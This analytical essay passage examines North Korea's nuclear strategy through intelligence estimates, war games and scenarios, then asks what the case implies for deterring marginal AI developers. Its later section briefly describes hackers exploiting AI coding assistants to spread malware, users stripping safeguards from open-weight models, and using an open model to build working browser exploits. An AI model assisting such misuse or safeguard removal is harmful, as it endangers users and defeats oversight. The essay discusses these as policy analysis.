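
In January 2023 American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of written judgement, on how Kim might use his arsenal up to 2030. They declassified its main conclusions that June. The National Intelligence Council's *North Korea* (2023) compares three strategies:

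- **Coercion.** Kim makes threats and perhaps uses limited force to win concessions, relying on his nuclear weapons to prevent a strong response. The council judged this the most likely strategy.
- **Offence.** He uses force, possibly including nuclear weapons, to seize territory and dominate the peninsula. The council thought this much less likely than coercion.
- **Defence.** He keeps the weapons only as a deterrent and gives up coercion. The council thought this very unlikely.

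The council therefore expected Kim to want more than to be left alone, but not to be bent on conquest. It thought he might take greater conventional risks, possibly including lethal attacks. He has kept making threats since then, but the database of provocations records no killings in the South up to July 2026. The council wrote that an offensive would become more likely if Kim thought he could overpower South Korea's army while keeping the Americans out and China on his side. A crisis that looked like his last chance could also make an offensive more likely.

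The council judged that Kim was unlikely to use nuclear weapons unless he believed both that his regime was in peril and that conventional or chemical weapons could not achieve his goals. This judgement concerns what he would do in a disastrous war and does not address how likely such a war is.

The declassified pages rank the strategies but don't give percentages or the levels of confidence that American agencies use to describe how good their evidence is. The agencies' published standards define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20% and "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. Applying that scale literally would imply a much higher risk of nuclear use than most analysts believe, so the ranking is more useful than the adjectives.

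Markus Garlauskas, who led American intelligence analysis of North Korea from 2014 to 2020, welcomed the release in an article for the Atlantic Council but pointed to two gaps. The published conclusions do not discuss a war between the United States and China, which he thought could greatly raise the risk of a North Korean attack. They also do not consider that South Korea might build its own bomb. The months between a decision to build one and a working weapon would be a logical time for Kim to strike.

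In their latest public assessment, from March 2026, U.S. intelligence agencies described a more confident North Korea that had gained equipment and combat experience from Russia, but judged that it was "likely to remain deterred by U.S. and allied forces" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). On the agencies' published scale, "likely" means 55% to 80%. They did not specify what North Korea is deterred from, and a reader could reasonably be surer that it is deterred from an invasion than from a limited attack. The agencies also warned that North Korea may use chemical weapons in a war or a clandestine attack, as its agents did when they killed Kim Jong Nam.

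### Three war games

Garlauskas has since directed three exercises, called Guardian Tiger, for a Pentagon agency that works on weapons of mass destruction. Teams representing governments and military commands decided turn by turn what to do. The Atlantic Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia* describes the first two, which were set in 2030 and involved more than sixty American officials, officers and outside experts. *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) describes the third, which was set in 2032 and had more than a hundred participants from seven countries, including South Korea and Japan.

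| Exercise | How the war began | North Korea's first nuclear strike | Allied response | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, first version | North Korea attacked the South's ships and island bases, then used chemical weapons | A low-yield explosion ostensibly aimed at a South Korean destroyer | The American teams could not agree on one | The organizers declared no result |
| I, second version | The same | A low-yield missile strike on the naval base at Chinhae | A large conventional strike | Negotiations, with Kim still in power |
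| II | China attacked Taiwan | A low-yield strike on a South Korean airbase | An offensive to remove Kim | The organizers thought it would probably stall before Pyongyang |
| III | North Korea attacked the South's islands and the fighting spread | A nuclear torpedo that sank a South Korean warship | Destruction of a Kim family villa complex | Nuclear attacks by both sides |

In the second version of Guardian Tiger I, Chinese troops had already entered North Korea, and the players representing Pyongyang expected their presence to restrain the Americans. The speed and force of the allied strike surprised them, but they considered the damage acceptable. The American players tried to warn North Korean officials over the country's mobile phone network that they would be personally responsible for any nuclear use, but the regime switched the network off.

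Guardian Tiger III escalated furthest. After the allies destroyed the villa complex at Wonsan, North Korea exploded a thermonuclear warhead over Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims. It then put Osan airbase out of action with a warhead of only 1.5 kilotons. The allies responded with a limited nuclear and conventional attack and an ultimatum that could have left Kim in power. North Korea's players rejected the ultimatum and hit Kunsan airbase with several tactical warheads. They thought the strike was proportionate because the allies had just used nuclear weapons against their short-range missiles. The allies then set out to end the regime and found themselves fighting Chinese forces. North Korea launched the retaliation it had planned in advance, and the organizers stopped the exercise without estimating the damage.

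The villa strike was the most instructive mistake. The allied players chose it because it was non-nuclear, and they made clear they were not trying to hit Kim. The North Korean team saw it as an attack on the ruling family, out of proportion to the loss of one ship, and as a sign that the allies were afraid to use nuclear weapons. The team would have considered a nuclear strike on a North Korean ship or port less escalatory and more resolute.

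### Scenarios on paper

The Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition at Nagasaki University (RECNA) and two partner institutes wrote scenarios instead of playing them. About thirty specialists suggested ideas at an online workshop in July 2021, a larger meeting reviewed the drafts that October, and the organizers commissioned eleven background papers. *Possible Nuclear Use Cases in Northeast Asia* (von Hippel, 2022) describes the resulting scenarios, set between 2025 and 2030.

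North Korea uses nuclear weapons first in five of the scenarios. In one, it explodes a small weapon over a minor South Korean target to get Washington to return to talks. In another, it mistakes an allied build-up for preparations to invade. It also fires when allied troops cross the border during unrest, when it invades the South during slow negotiations, and when Chinese soldiers enter the North to restore order. The invasion of the South has the least support in North Korea's behaviour since 1953. The scenario with Chinese soldiers suggests that Kim's arsenal may also be meant to keep out China, his patron.

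In another five, the United States is the first to use nuclear weapons. In one of these, an overconfident president believes that a single attack can destroy North Korea's whole arsenal. In another, technology that North Korea transferred contributes to a nuclear explosion elsewhere, and the United States retaliates. The remaining stories start with China, Russia, a newly nuclear-armed Japan or South Korea, or terrorists. Von Hippel finds that the same problems recur throughout the stories, including misread intentions, distracted leaders and poor communication, sometimes between allies.

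The RECNA project does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. Von Hippel explains that they had to be plausible but not necessarily likely, and he considers the probability of nuclear use very difficult or impossible to assess. He also notes that a number of scholars think North Korea is highly unlikely to fire first.

### What the games can and cannot establish

The organizers designed Guardian Tiger III to give North Korea plausible reasons for a limited nuclear attack at the start of each turn. The four attacks that followed are therefore no evidence of how often a real war would turn nuclear. An exercise that would include nuclear use whether the real risk was one in ten or nine in ten should not change anyone's estimate of that risk. The first two exercises are slightly more informative, because the North Korean teams made choices that the organizers had not expected. But the organizers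 also built those scenarios around the risk of nuclear use, and the same investigator ran all three exercises.

Players also cannot reproduce Kim's position. Current and former American officials played the enemy governments in the third exercise. They know North Korea's published doctrine well, but they were not risking their lives and had no rivals at home who might overthrow them. Experts who share an assumption about Kim can also repeat it in every game, which makes it look better established than it is.

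The games are better evidence about the allies, because many of the people who play them do similar jobs in real life. In Guardian Tiger III, the American teams spent so much effort responding to the last attack that they hardly prepared for the next one. The North Korean, Chinese and Russian teams complained that the Americans rejected their proposals without considering them, even when a proposal would have reduced the risk. Real officials may do better with real intelligence and more at stake, but they would also get less sleep, which could make their decisions worse.

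Washington and Seoul say that Kim's regime would not survive any use of nuclear weapons. In the second version of Guardian Tiger I, American players faced a nuclear strike and Chinese troops inside North Korea, and chose to negotiate with Kim. In Guardian Tiger II, the American players were already at war with China and tried to remove him. One exercise of each kind cannot establish a pattern, but the two show that leaders would still have to decide whether to carry out the threat, and could choose either course.

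### Strong or crumbling?

Roehrig and Logan think deterrence of a major war or nuclear attack is stronger than many observers fear. To win, North Korea would have to keep the United States out and then defeat a modern South Korean army alone. If it could not, it would probably have to use nuclear weapons soon after starting the war, and that would almost certainly end the regime. They think Kim knows this.

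They see more danger in a small clash that escalates. Nuclear weapons may embolden Kim to make limited attacks, South Korea has often been more willing than Washington to retaliate, and the two Koreas communicate badly. Measures that reassure Seoul, such as larger exercises, may also frighten Pyongyang without deterring it any further.

The Atlantic Council's 2023 study *Deterrence Is Crumbling in Korea* drew on more than a hundred experts and looked five to ten years ahead. CSIS's *North Korea* is similarly gloomy, arguing that Kim is building forces to coerce and dominate the South and perhaps to change the balance of power on the peninsula. That goes beyond what the 2023 estimate considered most likely, although a ruler who wants to dominate his neighbour can still decide that trying is too risky.

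Much of the disagreement disappears once the chance of a major war is separated from the chance that Kim would use nuclear weapons in one. To take invented figures, if the yearly chance of a major war is 1%, and Kim would use nuclear weapons in half of such wars, the yearly chance of nuclear use is 0.5%, or about 10% over twenty years. Roehrig and Logan mainly argue that a deliberate war is unlikely, while the Guardian Tiger exercises explore what would happen after a war had started, so their conclusions could both be right. The remaining disagreement is about whether a larger arsenal will make Kim more willing to start a war. The evidence on that is thin because he has not yet tried anything like it.

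### Would a small nuclear attack make sense to Kim?

Garlauskas and colleagues make the best case that deterrence would fail. Like Narang, they expect that if Kim were losing a conventional war, he would use a few nuclear weapons to stop it and threaten worse if it continued. One small nuclear explosion at sea or above an airbase could cripple a military target while killing few civilians. The threat to end the regime would then be hard to believe, since carrying it out would mean fighting through more nuclear attacks. The threat might even help Kim, because officials who expected to be punished with him would have less reason to abandon him.

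The argument holds even if Kim is neither mad nor optimistic. People tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a ruler who expects to die anyway will accept poor odds. Garlauskas and colleagues want the allies to be ready for nuclear use long before the regime is in immediate danger, which goes beyond the condition in the 2023 estimate.

Whether Kim would use nuclear weapons in a war he was losing depends on what defeat would mean. If the allies were only retaking an island or restoring the old front line, he could lose and keep his state and his life, and a nuclear attack would put both at risk. The United States in Vietnam, the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and Pakistan at Kargil all accepted defeats of that kind without using nuclear weapons. But none of their leaders expected to be killed by the enemy, so these cases are a poor guide to what Kim would do if an army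 were marching on Pyongyang.

Kim would also need his enemies to treat the attack as limited. In Guardian Tiger III, North Korea's players tailored each strike to a limited purpose and still ended up facing an attempt to destroy the regime, though the game is weak evidence of how likely that outcome is. Kim could instead hit the same airbases with conventional or chemical missiles. In the scenario for Guardian Tiger I, North Korea had already used chemical weapons on two South Korean military sites before play began.

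The case for limited nuclear use is therefore persuasive if Kim believes the allies are trying to remove him, and much weaker in a smaller war. The allies have some control over which kind of war he thinks he is in. Garlauskas and colleagues suggest threatening the individuals responsible for a nuclear attack instead of the whole regime, which would give other officials a reason to refuse. That might work on the officers, but it gives Kim no incentive to hold back because he would be the first person threatened.

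### The routes to failure, by the evidence behind them

Deterrence of limited attacks failed in 2010, and the threat of punishment did not stop North Korea from helping Syria build a reactor. There has been no major war or nuclear use since North Korea's first nuclear test, so the evidence about how either might happen is less direct. This section ranks the possible routes by the strength of that evidence, and a poorly documented route could still be the most dangerous.

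1. **A small clash grows into a war.** Real clashes began in 2010 and 2015, and in 2010 Washington had to talk Seoul out of a larger response. Roehrig and Logan consider this the likeliest path. Against it, every such clash since 1953 has stopped well short of war.
2. **Kim uses nuclear weapons in a war he is losing.** His 2022 law allows it, he has built suitable weapons, and his missile units have rehearsed attacks on ports and airfields. The 2023 estimate also treats danger to the regime as the main condition for nuclear use. No nuclear-armed ruler has yet faced that choice, so the evidence is about plans and motives.
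3. **One side mistakes the other's precautions for an attack.** Both Koreas have announced plans to strike first, and Trump's proposed evacuation in the winter of 2017–18 might have been misread. There is no public evidence that either side has come close to firing for this reason.
4. **A war over Taiwan spreads to Korea.** The United States has bases and troops that both wars would need, and China has a defence treaty with the North. Otherwise the evidence consists of expert judgement and one war game, and Kim might prefer to stay out and sell weapons.
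5. **Kim sets out to conquer the South.** His grandfather did it in 1950, but with Soviet backing and against a far weaker army. Seven decades without another attempt and the agencies' own ranking both count against it.
6. **An officer fires without a current order from Kim.** The constitution now allows him to delegate the decision, but outsiders do not know whether he has done so or what safeguards the weapons have.
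7. **Kim explodes a weapon over the South in peacetime to get attention.** This route rests almost entirely on scenario-writing. He has not held even an underground test since 2017, and in November 2026 he could have had Trump's attention by agreeing to meet him.

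## What the case says about marginal actors in AI development

Marginal actors in AI development are participants with little power, market share or standing to lose who may still be able to do great harm. North Korea can serve as a reassuring example when considering them. Fear for his own survival seems to have kept even the ruler of a poor, isolated and brutal dictatorship from using nuclear weapons, and the same fear might keep small or isolated AI developers from building something that could kill them. Whether this argument works depends on what those developers believe, how much they have to build for themselves, whether anyone could catch them, and how many of them there are.

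### Who has made the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the most prominent comparison between AI and nuclear strategy, proposes denying dangerous AI to marginal actors rather than relying on deterrence to restrain them. The paper predicts that great powers will deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, air strikes. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think deterrence is "restricted to rational actors" and do not trust it to work on what they call rogue actors, who include terrorists and small pariah states. To keep dangerous AI from these actors, they want governments to track advanced chips as they track fissile material and to guard the weights of powerful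 models against theft. Anyone with a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and enough computing power can run it.

Their policy may be right, but North Korea is a poor example of their reason for it. American intelligence considers Kim Jong Un rational, and he has behaved as if threats to his life matter to him. If threats would not keep him from misusing AI, that is more likely because he could get it cheaply and use it with little risk of punishment.

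Published criticism of *Superintelligence Strategy* has mostly been about the great powers. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues doubted in 2025 that threats of sabotage would be as stabilizing as threats of nuclear retaliation. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals could miss a breakthrough that did not need a large build-up of computers. This objection applies even more strongly to small developers.

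Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the North Korean case to AI directly. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", a page on the book's website, they write that countries like North Korea have not used their weapons because they understand that there are "no winners in a nuclear holocaust". They expect the same fear to make governments accept a ban on superintelligence, though they also want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force. Their comparison is one paragraph long, and detailed studies of what North Korea implies for AI developers seem to be rare.

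### Building a weapon and using one

North Korea built nuclear weapons in defiance of treaties, sanctions and its own allies, but it has not used them. Which of these facts is the better guide to AI depends on whether the danger comes from building AI or from using it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, completing a superintelligence would be fatal in itself, so building one would be like firing a nuclear weapon at one's own capital. A ruler who agreed with them would have at least as good a reason not to build one as Kim has not to use his weapons.

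A ruler who did not think building superintelligence was dangerous would see it as a source of wealth and protection, much as the Kims saw the bomb. North Korea's 26-year effort to reach its first nuclear test would then be the relevant history, and neither threats nor offers stopped that effort for good. The argument from North Korea's restraint therefore works only if the developer believes that building the system is dangerous or that someone will punish the attempt.

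### Would a marginal developer believe in the danger?

Under the decision rule used for Kim, a developer's choice depends heavily on how likely it thinks ruin is. A developer that values success at 100, the status quo at 60 and ruin at 0 will go ahead if it thinks the chance of ruin is below 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some country might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the evidence points to almost certain death. The developer in this example would stop if it believed the chance of ruin was 95%.

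Kim has good reason to believe in American retaliation. American bombing destroyed most of North Korea's cities in the Korean War, and he has watched the United States help overthrow or kill other rulers. A developer has no such evidence about the danger of superintelligence, because nobody has seen one, and has to rely on arguments that well-informed readers disagree about. A Lawfare review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares argues that their case depends on unsettled questions. A ruler who wanted the technology could easily find experts to tell him it was safe enough.

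Personalist rule could make this worse, because frightened engineers could hide their doubts about a system. Saddam Hussein's engineers told his son-in-law what he wanted to hear about their centrifuges, but the lie soon came out when a rotor cracked. Doubts about an AI system could stay hidden for much longer, because the system could perform well in every demonstration and still be dangerous.

On the other hand, a dictator has reason to fear a machine he cannot control. North Korea's new chatbot screens questions before answering them and blocks any about politics. A regime that worries about what a chatbot might tell a student is unlikely to hand important decisions to a system that might disobey. This is only an inference from how the regime treats people and information, but Kim could be cautious for this reason without accepting any argument about human extinction.

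For a developer who does believe in the danger, the technology would be a more credible threat than any foreign government. Kim can wonder whether an American president would risk San Francisco for Seoul, but an uncontrollable AI would kill its maker without anyone having to decide to retaliate. Deterrence also requires an assurance, which Schelling phrased as "if you stop I won't." The developer has no such assurance, because stopping makes it safe only if everyone else stops too.

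Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway, and that succeeding first would prevent it. The status quo is then worth only 30, and the developer will go ahead if it puts its own chance of ruin below 70%. A marginal developer should feel this pressure less than a leading one, because it is unlikely to succeed first.

### North Korea's own AI

North Korea has worked on AI for decades without coming close to the leaders. Hyuk Kim's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces the work back to Eunbyul, a 1998 program that played the board game Go. The country's first known chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, appeared at an exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of 38 North's analysis, reports that a university institute and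 a software company built it. The chatbot answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English and can translate. 38 North thinks it more likely runs on an American or Chinese model with freely available weights, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than on a North Korean one.

Academic papers give another hint of how far North Korean researchers have got. In June 2026 the State Academy of Sciences described a smaller version of the design of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026). The researchers trained it on Korean text and used it in a handwriting-recognition system. Published papers may understate what the military has, but nothing public suggests that North Korea is training anything near the frontier, or trying to. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t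 building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* describes a government that treats AI as a tool of national development and does not seem to be racing for the next breakthrough.

The military side is growing, though the evidence comes mostly from state media and South Korean intelligence:

- In September 2026 Kim toured munitions factories and called for weapons modernized with AI and automation, as Reddy (2026) reported in *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*.
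- In October state media announced the test of a torpedo, the Zam-2.0, that they said was equipped with AI. They released no pictures with the announcement, according to Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*.
- Later that month South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers that the North had created a body to lead its work on defence AI, according to Song Ji-won (2026), in *North Korea sets up body to lead defence AI*.

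A torpedo that steers itself needs nothing like a superintelligence, and "AI" in a North Korean announcement could mean almost any guidance software.

North Korea's hackers probably benefit more from AI than anyone else in the country. Experts at a South Korean conference in December 2025 said the North was using ChatGPT and similar systems to train hackers (Korea JoongAng Daily, *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*). In November 2026 Google described attacks on cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe by a group it suspects is North Korean. The group used AI to help deceive its targets and exploited AI coding assistants to spread malware, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026). Investigators also believe AI helped in the Binance theft (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI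 Chatbot*).

So far, Kim has used AI most visibly for theft, a kind of act that fear for his survival has never prevented. AI makes the thefts easier without making them more dangerous for him.

### Copying what others have built

A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph. Training a leading AI model from scratch can also be detected, because it takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. If every developer had to train from scratch, governments could watch the chips and data centres much as they watch Yongbyon.

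But many developers can skip that stage. Companies in the United States and China publish the weights of some of their models, which users can download and run offline. Kim Min-jung, a South Korean researcher, told Radio Free Asia that adapting such a model to another language takes only a few older chips. Export controls can keep the best chips out of North Korea, she said, but a published model carries the results of using them "across borders in a single file". Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because plutonium can't be copied and passed on as stolen model weights can.

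AI models whose weights are published are not far behind the best models whose weights companies keep private. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap in *Open-weight models*, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds an estimate by the British government's AI institute.

| What the comparison measured | Published | How far open models trailed |
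|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking and other cyber skills (British institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking and other cyber skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show the overall gap closing, but a steady gap can still matter. If the lag stays at four months, a marginal actor would have roughly the same ability in April that the leaders had in December. Epoch AI compares the average gap in ability during the first months of 2026 to the difference between two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

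Hardware still limits what a poor country can do with a downloaded AI model. According to 38 North, North Korea's lack of large data centres could hamper its use of the most advanced models. That would matter most to a government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once. The limit is weaker for smaller jobs. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics chips trailed the best models by a year or less.

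The lag is somewhat reassuring. An actor who only copies cannot be the first to build a superintelligence. By the time a model can be downloaded, the leading companies have spent months learning what it can do and have a stronger one to use for defence. If a published model could kill everyone, its developer would have faced that danger before Kim did.

This lag offers limited comfort, partly because defenders are often slower than their tools allow. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, to study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to the browser's users. They produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Once a model's weights are published, users can also strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights. Stealing unreleased weights would remove the lag altogether.

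A successful ban could also make developers that copy the leaders more important. If the leading companies stopped, a marginal developer four months behind would soon catch up and have nothing left to copy. To go further, it would need either many chips, which governments might detect, or methods that use fewer chips and might escape detection.

### Could anyone identify and punish it?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the United States, China, Russia and other powers believed their survival depended on nobody building a superintelligence, and made clear that they would act in self-defence, even a ruler who doubted the danger would probably not test them. This would be ordinary deterrence, and Kim's restraint is good evidence that a sceptic can respond to it, since he can fear American bombers without sharing Washington's view of nuclear weapons.

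The attempt to keep North Korea from getting the bomb is a less encouraging precedent. China and Russia opposed its first test and voted for sanctions, but nobody attacked, and North Korea kept its programme. The coalition that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would be more determined, because its members would think their own lives were at stake. Their precedent for using force is the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no bomb and nothing like the artillery facing Seoul. An air strike on a data centre near Pyongyang would carry the same risks as a strike on Yongbyon, so North Korea's nuclear weapons would also protect its data centres.

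Most small AI developers have nothing like North Korea's artillery to protect them. The government of a start-up in California or a laboratory in Switzerland can inspect it, fine it or seize its computers. These developers may be easier to restrain than Kim because nobody has to threaten a war to do it. Developers are harder to restrain when their governments protect them or do not know what the developers are doing.

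Finding them is a separate problem. Suppose a developer expects to gain 10 from a forbidden project and to lose 60 if someone catches and punishes it. With no other considerations, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in six. That chance could be well above one in six for a project that fills a large data centre, but close to zero for a few people adapting a downloaded model.

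Misuse is easier to notice than development, but the culprit may still be unclear. Google could say only that it suspected a North Korean group. Even a confident accusation, like the FBI's after the Bybit theft, may pose little threat to the culprit. If the harm were an AI that nobody could control, finding out who had built it would come too late to deter anyone.

### Does an outsider have less to lose?

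North Korea has avoided major war no matter how isolated it was, which weakens the idea that exclusion makes an actor reckless. An isolated AI developer might be just as careful if its leaders thought their lives depended on caution.

Without that belief, a small developer may have little at stake. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so fines of $10 million and $10 billion would be equally ruinous to a start-up with $5 million. Its founders might go to prison, but in most countries they would not expect to die. A large company has more money and reputation to lose, although it may also have more to gain. In this respect Kim is a misleading model for marginal actors, because he would lose his country, his dynasty and probably his life.

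Exclusion can also limit what an actor is able to build. North Korea cannot legally buy the best chips, and most foreign companies will not work with it. But its isolation is incomplete. In October 2026 the Russian and North Korean education ministers agreed to expand exchanges in AI, according to *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026). Such help could make North Korea more capable. It would also give Russia something to withhold, though Russia has shown little interest in restraining North Korea.

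### One actor or fifty

Even if North Korea is a fair example of how a marginal actor behaves, the world may have to rely on many such actors showing restraint. The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of actors in the same way that the risk of nuclear use grows with the number of years. If each of n independent actors has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

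| Chance for each actor | 1 actor | 10 actors | 50 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |

If each actor poses a 1% risk, the total risk is about 10% for ten actors and about 39% for fifty. If instead 49 actors each pose a 0.1% risk and the fiftieth poses a 5% risk, the total is about 9.5%, and the fiftieth contributes about as much as the others combined. The total therefore depends more on the least cautious developer than on the average one, and North Korea's record provides no evidence about how the least cautious one would behave.

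The same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. Suppose that building a certain system would be disastrous, and that each of fifty developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one will go ahead is then 92%. Even if all fifty are well-meaning and afraid of death, the most optimistic developer's error is enough to get the system built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

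The formula exaggerates the danger if the actors are not independent. Fifty developers who adapt the same published model share its flaws. In the extreme case, either all of them fail or none does, and a 1% risk for each is also a 1% risk in total. Developers may also learn from each other's accidents, as long as those accidents don't kill everyone. An early accident that killed a few people could frighten the other developers, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Washington and Moscow.

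Much then depends on how many actors could cause a catastrophe. In the optimistic case, superintelligence will continue to need enormous data centres, so only a few companies and governments can build it. They would be visible and have a lot to lose, and other governments could bargain with them or threaten them. Thousands of smaller groups might misuse older models, but each could do only limited harm, and defenders would have better models. Under those conditions, a world with many marginal developers could be unpleasant but survivable, about as manageable as one with North Korean hackers.

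In the pessimistic case, better methods and cheaper hardware will keep lowering the cost of building a given AI capability. A capability that three companies have this year might be available to fifty groups a few years later, and deterrence would have to work on all of them, including those that nobody had identified. Denying them access, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would reduce the number of actors and what each could do, but access to some capabilities can no longer be denied because the weights of models that have them have been published.

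Which case is closer to the truth depends mainly on how much computing the most dangerous systems will need, and North Korea's nuclear history can't help us estimate that. It does show how demanding a policy of relying on fear would be. To keep the total yearly risk from fifty independent actors at 1%, each actor's yearly risk would have to be about one in 5,000. Even for Kim, twenty years without nuclear use cannot rule out a yearly risk hundreds of times higher than that.
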